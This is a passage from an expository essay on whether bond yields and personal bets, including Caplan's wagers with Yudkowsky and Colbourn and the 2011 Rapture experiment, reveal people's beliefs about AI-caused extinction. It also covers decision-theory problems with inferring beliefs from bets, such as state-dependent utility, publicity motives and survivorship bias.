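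Chow and colleagues had considered inequality and thought it would matter less. Rich people own most of the wealth, so their wish to spend early should count most. Chow and colleagues also doubted that growth of 30% could leave most people behind. Maresca's argument also applies only if people survive. Fear of extinction would still push yields up, but fear of poverty could hide the effect.

Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that "economic growth" isn't one thing. If growth mainly means more of the same goods, people get tired of them and an extra dollar matters less. But if it brings new goods, such as treatments that add years to life, money could stay very useful, and people would have good reason to save for those goods. Chow and colleagues list growth through new goods among the cases in which rates might not rise.

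### How high real yields are now

At the end of 2022, the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6%. It had averaged 0.7% over the year and had been below zero in March. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong.

Real yields are much higher now. The US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973% on 20 August 2026, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). EconoTimes gives a ten-year real yield of 2.92% for 16 November.

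The 30-year rate had reached 2.75% in March. In the Mercatus Center's podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said this was still within historical norms and nothing like what you would see if investors shared the expectations of AI common in San Francisco. He thought rates could rule out growth of 30% a year any time soon, but that growth of 5% would be hard to detect.

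How much room these yields leave for the end depends on what they would be without any thought of AI, and nobody can observe that. The table's formula gives the following answers for different baselines:

| Real yield without AI | Chance of the end within 10 years, from a 2.92% yield | Chance of the end within 30 years, from a 2.97% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | None | None |
| 2% | 9% | 25% |
| 1% | 17% | 44% |
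| 0% | 25% | 58% |

A baseline of 1% isn't absurd, given that the 30-year rate averaged less than that in 2022. So if the Ramsey rule is roughly right, real yields are good evidence that investors don't see a 50% chance of the world ending within ten years, but poor evidence that they don't see a 25% chance of it ending within thirty.

Most explanations for the recent rise in bond yields have little to do with the end of the world. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, shows that the increase in ten-year yields since February 2026 is mostly in the real rate rather than expected inflation. TipsWatch mainly blames the inflation shock from the war in Iran, along with heavier borrowing by governments and companies. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, also points to bond sales by AI companies. Borrowing billions for data centres helps push up interest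 rates whether or not the lenders expect AI to change the world.

Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They think most of that fifth comes from expectations of growth rather than from borrowing. This fits the first half of Chow and colleagues' argument, but an effect of that size suggests somewhat faster growth rather than explosive growth.

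Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, doubt even this much. They studied the neutral real rate, the short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Most estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Their own estimates fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points over the three-day periods around AI news. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

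### Thirty model releases

Measuring how market prices change around AI news avoids the need to guess a baseline. Andrews and Farboodi did this first, using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors take transformative AI seriously, a surprisingly good model should change the yields on government bonds, which otherwise have no direct connection to AI.

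Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release. Much of the fall came in the two or three weeks before the release date, possibly because outsiders had already tried some of the models.

A lot of other news moved bonds in those years, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how often chance alone would produce such a pattern. They repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and after a correction for testing many bonds at once, the probability of a result at least as extreme was about 4%. For a 30-day window it was 13%. A second test, which kept the release dates and shifted the bond data in time, gave 8% and 15%.

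They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. For 17 releases, the typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around the release date, and for the other 13 it moved further away. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 that looked like good news for AI progress, where the result was stronger, with a probability of less than 1% in the shorter window. One release came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, but removing any one, two or three dates didn't change the direction of the result.

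Under the Ramsey rule, a lower yield means that investors either expect slower growth or see less chance of extinction or unlimited abundance. In a simple version of their model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these declines total 1.47 and 2.93 points respectively.

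The second figure is hard to take literally. For the yearly risk to fall by 2.93 percentage points, investors must have put it at 2.93% or more before ChatGPT came out. Yet the 30-year real rate at the end of 2022, which should have included all of that risk, was 1.6%. Andrews and Farboodi also find the figures surprisingly large and call some of the model's assumptions implausible.

They use the same-date result as a further check. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked one that pay on the same day both become worthless if the world ends before then, so a change in the chance of the end can't alter the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change around the releases for bonds maturing in nine years or more, so something other than the chance of the end must have changed, possibly expected inflation.

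Other economists have suggested explanations that don't require investors to expect slower growth:

| Explanation | Why yields would fall after good AI news | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal gains | People who buy safe bonds expect AI to make them poorer, so they save more | Doesn't explain why yields fail to rise after disappointing releases |
| A glut of savings | AI enriches wealthy people, who save much of what they gain | The same |
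| Safer government debt | Faster growth would make it easier for the US government to repay | The same, and the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved |

Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the disappointing releases weren't bad news. Metaculus users raised their probability of human-level AI by 2040 by an average of 0.5 points around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around the good ones. A further complication is that the economist Daniel Björkegren found that yields rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

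So investors do seem to react to AI progress, and more strongly than you would expect if they saw AI as just another product. But growing fear of extinction should produce the opposite reaction.

### Nobody gets paid for foreseeing extinction

Yudkowsky doesn't think bond prices would reveal the danger even if some traders saw it clearly. In his reply to the 2023 essay, he argued that prices usually contain good forecasts because a trader who is right early makes money when everyone else finds out. Traders who foresaw the damage from Covid could buy the right investments, wait a few weeks and collect. With extinction by AI, everyone may never agree that the traders who foresaw it were right.

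Suppose a trader learns in 2026 that AI will kill everyone in 2030. The obvious trade is to sell a 30-year real bond short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later at a lower price. If real yields rise from 3% to 4%, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years loses about a quarter of its value, and the trader keeps the difference. But yields will rise for this reason only if many other investors become convinced too, and the trader benefits only if that happens while there is still time to spend the profit. If the others remain unconvinced until the last day, the trader will have paid the costs of the trade for four years and earned nothing.

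The trade is therefore a bet on what other investors will believe in 2028 or 2029. Yudkowsky expects that most of them will never believe the end is coming. He imagined that a week before it, the sharpest bond traders would take time off to be with their families but still wouldn't trade on that belief, because they would be dead if they were right and out of a job if they were wrong. He thought an asteroid would be different because everyone could agree that it was coming.

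He accepted that someone who is sure the world will end in 2030 shouldn't save for retirement, but he denied that this person can expect to make money in the bond market.

One reply is that the person can gain by borrowing, since a loan due in 2040 provides money now, even if no one else agrees with them. But such a loan is hard to get, and a few thousand convinced borrowers won't move the market for US government debt. Successful traders can reinvest their profits and make larger trades until the price is right, while someone who borrows to spend has nothing to reinvest.

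Millions of worried savers could raise interest rates by saving less, as the Ramsey rule requires, and they could do so without any hope of a trading profit. On most subjects, a few well-informed traders can correct everyone else's mistakes, but on extinction a low rate would mostly reflect the average saver's opinion, weighted by wealth, and the average saver may never have thought about it. Even that opinion has little effect on the many bonds that pension funds and banks hold because of regulation. A pension manager who stopped providing for the years after 2045 because they expected the world to have ended might well be breaking the law.

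A stronger reply is that the end may not come as a surprise. AI could first bring several years of very fast growth, or wars and terrorist attacks that frighten people, and real rates would then rise while traders were still alive to profit. Chow and colleagues had made a similar point in the original essay. They wrote that to refuse the trade, you must both expect AI to take over more or less overnight and be very sceptical that markets process information well. Yudkowsky answered that he only needed to be realistic about markets, since investors had been slow to react even to Covid, when early traders did make money.

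Anyone who followed the essay's advice in January 2023 and bet on higher real rates should have made money by now. The 30-year bond that the Treasury first sold in February 2026 had fallen by August to about $88 per $100 of face value, before adjusting for inflation. So a believer in AI doom can profit from the trade. But most analysts attribute the rise in rates to war, inflation and borrowing, so the profit doesn't show that other investors had come to share the belief.

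Low yields are stronger evidence against doom if several years of obvious growth or danger would come first. Traders would have a reason to anticipate those years, so a ten-year real yield below 3% is evidence that they don't expect them soon. If everyone would die without much warning, traders have no such reason, and the same yield is only weak evidence about the danger.

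## What these bets reveal about belief

Bond prices combine the opinions of millions of investors. To find out what one person believes about the end of the world, you have to offer that person a choice. The cleanest such test took place in California in May 2011, with people who expected the world to end within two weeks.

### Five dollars now or five hundred in June

Harold Camping, the president of the Christian broadcaster Family Radio, announced that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011. He said God would take the saved up to heaven that day, and everyone else would suffer for five months until God destroyed the world in October. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars advertising the prediction, including on 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries. If Camping was right, money would be worthless to everyone after 21 May, whether they were in heaven or suffering on Earth.

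In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) describe setting up a table outside Camping's Bible study on two Sundays, 8 and 15 May, and asking his followers to choose between $5 that day and a larger sum four weeks later. They offered the same choice to members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also think Judgment Day is near, but they believe nobody can know the date.

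The researchers used a standard technique called the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. Each person saw a picture of 50 balls, marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 at once. The researchers then tossed a coin to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew a ball from a bag. If the person had circled the amount on the ball, they got a cheque for it dated four weeks ahead; otherwise they got a $5 cheque dated that day.

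The smallest amount a person circles is their cutoff, and the method gives them no reason to misstate it. The circles determine only whether they take the amount on the ball, not how large it is. Someone who would be happy to wait for $20 but circles only $100 and above will get $5 if the amount on the ball is $50.

A person's cutoff, v, depends on the chance s that the world will still be there, and on how much they value a dollar in four weeks compared with a dollar today, δ:

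5 = δ × s × v

A perfectly patient person (δ = 1) who gave the Rapture a 50% chance would want $10, and one who gave it 80% would want $25.

| | Camping's followers | Adventists |
|---|---|---|
| People whose choices counted | 23 | 29 |
| Median cutoff | $500 | $7 |
| Average cutoff | $487 | About $20 |

All but one of Camping's followers would have needed at least $500 to wait rather than take $5 at once, and nearly all of them preferred the $5 to any later amount on offer. The remaining follower would wait for $200. The researchers surveyed 27 people at the Bible study but excluded a mother and daughter who had discussed the choice and two visitors who weren't members.

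To turn the cutoffs into beliefs, Augenblick and colleagues took the discount factor δ from the Adventists, whose median cutoff of $7 makes it 5/7. A follower with a cutoff of $500 then gives the world at most a 1.4% chance of surviving, which means at least a 98.6% chance of the Rapture. The person who would wait for $200 gives the Rapture a 96.5% chance.

This calculation depends on the Adventists. At a bank's interest rate, $5 grows by a cent or two in four weeks. Assuming that rate would have made the typical Adventist appear to believe there was a 29% chance of the world ending in the next month. A better explanation for their choices is that people want a couple of dollars extra for the bother of keeping a cheque. The Adventists did think the end was coming, and on average gave Judgment Day about a 40% chance of arriving in their lifetimes. But spread over forty years, that is only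 about 0.1% for any four weeks, too little to affect the choice.

Several other things made the results easier to interpret. The wait was short, so followers' jobs, wealth and plans had little time to change. People chose privately and anonymously, so they couldn't impress fellow believers by refusing the money. The researchers owed the later payment, so it didn't matter whether someone who expected the end would repay a debt. The Adventists received the same promise of a later cheque and mostly accepted it, so doubt that strangers would honour the cheque probably doesn't explain the followers' choices.

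The researchers also varied the chance that the choice would count, to find out whether people believe less when belief costs them more money. For half the participants this depended on one coin toss, and for the others on four heads in a row, a chance of about 6%. In the researchers' model, which builds on Pascal's argument that believing in God is in a person's interest, some people adopt a belief because they think it will earn them a place in heaven. A person who would take any amount above $5 could expect $79 if the researchers drew a ball. Insisting on $5 therefore cost about $37 on average with one toss, and less than $5 with four. Followers made much the same choices either way.

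Augenblick and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment with only 23 people could have missed anything but a large effect. Ethics rules also prevented them from offering thousands of dollars. For somebody who thinks that salvation depends on believing completely, $37 isn't much to give up to avoid a small betrayal of their faith. The choice was hidden from other followers, but they would have believed that God could see it. Still, most of the followers also said in an unpaid survey that they were certain, and several were winding up their finances. Anyone who had emptied their bank account would have badly needed $500 in June if the world had survived, which makes their refusal stronger evidence of what they expected.

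### The same bet from different beliefs

Beliefs are hard to infer from bets because a bet also depends on how badly the bettor will need money. It reveals only the probability of an outcome multiplied by the value of a dollar to the bettor if that outcome happens. When the value of a dollar differs from one outcome to another, economists call this state-dependent utility.

The economist Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Leonard Savage, who had shown how to derive a person's probabilities from their choices. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, develops an example from their correspondence. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure well, so she wants to know what he thinks of her chances. A decision theorist tries to find out by offering him bets on the outcome.

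Suppose Smith thinks there is a 50% chance that she will die. What his bets suggest depends on what money would mean to him without her:

| If she dies, Smith would be | Value of a dollar to him then | Chance of death he believes in | Chance of death his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as before | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Downhearted, and enjoy everything half as much | 0.5 | 50% | 33% |
| Devastated, and indifferent to money | 0 | 50% | 0% |

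More bets won't reveal how likely Smith thinks an outcome is, because Smith makes the same choices if you double the outcome's probability and halve the value of money in it. Savage replied that the problem was serious, "but I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". Tsakas (2025) quotes the exchange in *Belief identification by proxy* and thinks that nobody has yet found a solution that everyone accepts.

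Like someone who bets on extinction without being paid first, the devastated husband won't pay anything for a contract that pays out in the bad outcome. Bonds and bets that pay on the same date likewise don't reflect the chance that the world will end. Baccelli distinguishes two reasons for this, both of which lead to the same bets. An event is "cognitively null" for people who think it can't happen, and "conatively null" for people who think it may happen but wouldn't care about money if it did.

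One remedy is to ask people about imaginary situations as well as real bets. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) and *On the Representation of Beliefs by Probabilities* (Karni, 2003) show how to combine the two. A researcher might ask Smith to compare having $50 after his wife's death with having $50 after her recovery, in lotteries whose probabilities the researcher has set. His answers show what money is worth to him in each case, and dividing that out of his real bets leaves his own probabilities. Schervish and colleagues (1990) also proposed having people compare lotteries in different outcomes.

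Nobody can watch Smith make these choices, because he can't choose whether his wife lives. The remedy is also incomplete in the case that matters here. If he says that he wouldn't care about money after her death, we learn why he refuses the bet, but he could refuse it however likely he thought her death was. Similarly, we could learn that a person has no use for money after extinction without learning how likely they think extinction is.

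Tsakas proposes a way to use only real bets. In his example, a disease has paralysed a woman's husband, and she would enjoy money more if he recovered. He enters a trial that gives him either a drug or a placebo, with equal probability. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he was given. So she can make two bets on whether he got the drug, one that counts only if he recovers and one that counts only if he doesn't.

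Suppose the first bet shows that she would think it 75% likely that he got the drug if he recovered, and the second that she would think it 33% likely if he didn't. The two figures have to average out to the 50% she knows to be true. If R is the chance of recovery,

0.75 × R + 0.33 × (1 − R) = 0.5

which gives an R of about 40%. We have learned what she thinks of his chances without asking her to bet on them. But the same trick would fail for extinction, because one of the two bets would have to pay out after everyone had died.

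Paying the doom side first avoids the worst of the problem, since both payments take place while money is useful. The product doesn't go away, though. It is now the chance of survival multiplied by the value of a later dollar compared with one today. Ignoring interest, here are three people who would all be exactly indifferent to receiving $100 now and owing $200 in 2030:

| What they expect if the world survives | Value of a 2030 dollar, compared with one today | Chance they give to the end |
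|---|---|---|
| The same income as now | 1 | 50% |
| Twice the income | 0.5 | 0% |
| Half the income | 2 | 75% |

An extreme optimist and an extreme pessimist about the future can accept the same bet. Colbourn expected his investments to more than double by 2028, so he could have accepted Grilo's terms even if he saw no danger at all, provided his spending rose with his wealth.

The economist Noah Smith made a related objection, which the LessWrong post *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* quotes. A bet may just offset a risk the bettor already has, as when a farmer who thinks hail is unlikely insures against it. Smith and Tyler Cowen, another economist, concluded that people's whole portfolios reveal their beliefs, while bets reveal "personality traits and public posturing". Caplan replied, in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, that Cowen and Smith should then be able to tell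 what a random person thinks by looking at that person's portfolio.

That is a fair challenge, because most people's investments reveal very little about their opinions. But it doesn't make a single bet good evidence of belief. Dourado writes in *Some points on betting* that everyone in the argument came to accept that clever hedging can separate a bet from a belief, and that much of what people have at stake is in things they can't trade, which was Cowen's point. Yudkowsky has spent his career warning about AI, so $200 is a very small part of what he has at stake in the subject.

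### What Yudkowsky and Colbourn wanted

Yudkowsky explained his motive in a comment under Caplan's 2017 announcement. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against the program AlphaGo in its Go match with Lee Sedol and the other against Donald Trump in the presidential election. Caplan had again won all of his bets. Yudkowsky therefore asked to bet Caplan that AI would destroy the world by 2030, so that Caplan's winning streak and his own losing streak would both work in humanity's favour.

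He added that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". But he thought readers might infer something from how, when he was joking to himself about what to ask of Caplan's luck, survival until 2030 seemed like the most he could reasonably request.

Some readers took the joke half seriously. Kevin Dick guessed that Yudkowsky saw a tiny chance that Caplan's betting influenced events, which would make the bet cheap insurance for the human race. A reader called blink doubted that Yudkowsky could give the idea much probability, but agreed that his obvious wish to lose made it impossible to work out what he believed.

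Even a little amusement can change what a bet reveals about belief. At a 2% real interest rate, Yudkowsky's terms made sense if he put the chance of the world ending at 35% or more. If he also got $55 worth of amusement from the bet, they made sense even if he was certain that the world would survive.

Colbourn's other motive was publicity, which he called the major one. He said that if the discussion got even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did, "that's a win". One reader thought the long comment thread under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* was evidence that he had got what he wanted, even if he could have found better odds.

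Others thought this spoiled the bet as evidence. One wrote that "doing weird signaling stuff with bets worsens the signal" that bets give about what people really think. The reader who disapproved of using publicity to make up for financial losses saw this as a general weakness of prediction markets, especially those with few traders. That reader gave the more extreme example of the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who bet in 2023 that bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days.

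The critics' arithmetic is right. At a 5% real interest rate, Colbourn needed to put the chance of never repaying at 40% to break even. If the publicity was also worth €5,000 to him in 2024, 10% would have been enough. If it was worth about €6,700, the bet was worth making even if he saw no chance of doom.

Hardly anyone would pay thousands of euros to publicise a danger they thought was imaginary, so the bet is good evidence that Colbourn was seriously worried about AI. But it doesn't show much about whether he put the probability of doom above 40%, because someone who put it at 10% might also want to warn everyone. His own statements that the probability was about 50% or 60% are better evidence of his estimate than the bet is.

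Camping's followers had no such reasons to bet. Their choices were anonymous, so they couldn't use them for publicity, and they had no famous opponent whose luck might help them. We also know what similar people who didn't believe the prophecy chose, but nobody has found out what terms Yudkowsky or Colbourn would have accepted for the same money if they hadn't been worried about AI.

### Acceptance, price, size and refusal

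When interpreting an end-of-the-world bet, it helps to consider separately what a person agreed to, at what price and for how much money. People arguing about these bets often treat any bet as proof of belief and any refusal as proof of bluffing.

If someone bets on the end of the world at a given price, that shows only that they put its probability somewhere above the break-even point, assuming they have no other motive and could not borrow more cheaply elsewhere.

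The experiment in 2011 did better because people revealed the price at which they would change their minds. Caplan could have used the same method. He could have asked Yudkowsky to write down the largest repayment he would promise in return for $100, and then drawn a repayment at random, with no bet if it was higher than Yudkowsky's figure. At a 2% real interest rate over 12.96 years, these answers would have meant:

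| Largest repayment he would promise for $100 | Chance he gives to the end by 2030 |
|---|---|
| $129 | 0% |
| $200 | 35% |
| $1,290 | 90% |
| $12,900 | 99% |

Yudkowsky's 2008 bet is more informative about price, because he promised to repay $1,000, a hundred times what he received and the same ratio that Camping's followers turned down. If he was betting for the money, he must have thought there was only a 1% or 2% chance that he would ever have to pay, because either the world would end or nobody would build the AI in question. But he might also have made the promise because he enjoyed the argument.

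Critics have mostly complained that the bets are too small. Silas Barta, commenting on the 2017 bet, mocked the idea of signalling sincerity about "the most weighty matters of the day" with sums that are trivial compared with one's income over the length of the bet. For Caplan, $100 over thirteen years comes to less than $8 a year. A year earlier, another reader had called the amounts Caplan wagers a pittance compared with his salary, and doubted that all his outstanding bets totalled more than $1,000 (Econlib 2016). Colbourn's €20,000 was a much larger commitment, but still at most about 4% of his expected net worth.

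A small stake matters mainly because motives other than belief can then explain the bet. Amusement worth $55 to the bettor can explain a $100 bet but not a $100,000 one. Still, a small stake isn't evidence of weak belief. The experiment offered only $5 immediately, and people who are quite sure the world will end still have reason to limit what they would owe if they were wrong. Colbourn's offer to bet up to $250,000 suggests more confidence than the contract he signed, but he never had to honor it.

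In Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically*, Caplan argues that people who refuse to bet at all know "deep down" that they don't know what they're talking about. According to Caplan, Cowen thinks bets have no value as evidence and asks why anyone with such good foresight doesn't own a successful hedge fund.

A reply on Econlib compares Caplan's view to a playground dare. Some boys dare Freddy to pull Mary's ponytail, and when he refuses, they tell him he's afraid. He may be afraid, or he may just be polite. People likewise have reasons for not betting other than doubting what they said.

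Some of Camping's followers at the Bible study refused to take part in the experiment because it seemed too much like gambling, or like working on the Sabbath. Augenblick and colleagues thought these were probably the stricter Christians, so it would be a mistake to read their refusal as a sign of doubt.

A reader of the 2016 Econlib post criticized people who aren't confident enough in a claim to risk a tiny part of their wealth on it, but would have the state restrict other people's freedom because of it. The reader argued that they are risking others' freedom for reasons they wouldn't accept for risking their own money. The argument would apply to people who want to ban advanced AI but won't bet on doom.

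The challenge to bet works against someone who says that doom is nearly certain, but not against someone who thinks it is 10% likely. That person should refuse the terms Colbourn accepted, because they would expect to lose money unless the probability of doom were at least 40%. Yet a 10% chance that everyone will die is an excellent reason to restrict AI. A bet at even money tests whether someone thinks an event is more likely than not, and most precautions are worth taking at much lower probabilities.

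So refusing such a bet is informative only if the person claims a probability well above the break-even figure, wants to spend more before the end, and has no cheaper way to get the money. Caplan's question about why believers in doom don't borrow heavily is a similar test, and many of the same explanations apply.

### Only one side can be seen to win

The published record of bets on extinction can contain only wins for the side that bet on survival, because nobody would be left to record a loss. Caplan, for example, wins his bets with Yudkowsky and Colbourn if people are still alive on 1 January 2030, and loses them if AI has killed everyone by then.

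Caplan believes that a single bet counts in the winner's favour and that a long run of wins is a strong sign of good judgment. According to the reply on Econlib, he had won almost all of his several dozen bets. But a record also depends on what someone bets on. One reader of the 2017 announcement pointed out that he could bet ten believers in hyperinflation $100 each that it wouldn't happen by 2030, and would then have no right to boast about ten wins. Ted Sanders thought Caplan's real skill was in "finding people to make bad bets".

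Someone who bets against hyperinflation can lose in public, but if someone loses a bet against human extinction, nobody is left to see it. Suppose there are 200 planets like ours, each with its own Caplan. On 100 of them, AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2030, and on the other 100 it has a 95% chance. By 2030, about 90 of the safer planets and five of the dangerous ones still have people on them. Caplan has a perfect record on all 95, including the five where extinction was very likely.

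The earliest deadline in any of these contracts passed in July 2026. More than a billion people were alive, so Colbourn owed bruce the first of his two payments. This is almost no evidence of who was right, because someone who thought the risk was 13% a year, the figure at which that deed breaks even, would have given the world about an 83% chance of lasting that long.

### What survival to 2030 would show

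Suppose three people forecast the chance that AI will kill everyone before 2030. One says 10%, one says 50% and one says 95%. You have no idea whose figure is right, so you give each a one in three chance of being right.

Bayes' rule multiplies each forecaster's share by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. If the world survives, the multipliers are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05, which add up to 1.45. The first forecaster's share becomes 0.9 / 1.45, or 62%.

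| Forecast of doom | Chance it gave to survival | Your confidence in it before | Your confidence in it after survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 33% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 34% |
| 95% | 5% | 33% | 3% |

Survival is strong evidence against a forecast that gave doom a 95% chance, but only weak evidence against one that gave it 50%. It favours a forecast of 0% over one of 10% by only 10 to 9, so someone who gave doom a 10% chance could lose a bet with Caplan in 2030 without the loss being much evidence against their forecast.

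The calculation is harder for Yudkowsky, because he said he had no strong view when he made the bet. If we assume he gave the world a 35% chance of ending, the break-even figure at a 2% interest rate, then the world's survival is only weak evidence for a sceptic like Caplan, favouring his view by about 1.5 to 1.

People disagree about whether survival should count even this much. On one view, anyone who looks in 2030 is bound to see a surviving world, whichever forecaster was right, because nobody could be around to observe that everyone had died. The multipliers should then all be 1, and your confidence in each forecaster should stay at a third.

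Philosophers often use the example of a firing squad to discuss what people can learn from their own survival. Fifty trained marksmen fire at a prisoner, and he finds that he is still alive. Although he couldn't have observed his own death, he should still conclude that they probably meant to miss. Before they fired, he could have worked out that he was much more likely to survive if they planned to miss, and he can still use that reasoning afterwards.

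The example of the imaginary planets supports the prisoner's view. Ninety of the 95 surviving planets are of the safer kind, so a survivor who doesn't know which kind they live on should be about 95% confident that it is the safer one. The planet's survival is evidence of safety, but its Caplan's perfect record adds nothing further, because every surviving planet has a Caplan with the same record. An opponent of this view can answer that there is only one Earth and that nobody drew it from a collection of planets. They can also say that if every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, some survivors will see Caplan win whatever the odds were.

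The prisoner's side seems stronger for these bets, because Caplan and Yudkowsky were both alive in 2017 and could say in advance how likely they were to reach 2030. The opposite view is more plausible for the distant past. We can't easily conclude from humanity's long survival that extinction is rare, because if our ancestors had died out, no one would be here to consider the question.

Even if survival counts as evidence against a prediction of doom, it may count only against the predicted date. Someone could give doom a 95% chance by 2030 because they are sure that superintelligence will arrive by then and nearly sure that it will be fatal. If it hasn't arrived by 2030, they were wrong about the timing, but their belief that it would be fatal remains untested. Survival counts against that belief only if superintelligence has arrived.

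Losing sides often say that only the date was wrong. Camping's followers began saying this within hours of the predicted start. The moderator of their online forum posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that the Rapture would come at midnight in Jerusalem. After midnight passed, someone pointed out that the theory had ignored daylight saving time. On 23 May, Camping announced that a spiritual judgment had occurred. Yudkowsky's clause about appearances rules out a claim like Camping's.

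Moving the date can be reasonable rather than an excuse. Suppose someone gives doom a 50% chance by 2030 and a 95% chance by 2060. If they are alive in 2030, half of the possible futures are left, and doom comes by 2060 in 45 of those 50 percentage points, so they should now give it a 90% chance. They have lost the bet, but their original figures still justify almost as much worry as before. Camping's followers couldn't argue this, because they had put all their probability on one day. To prove in 2030 that they aren't making the same kind of excuse, the believer in AI doom would need to have published both figures beforehand.
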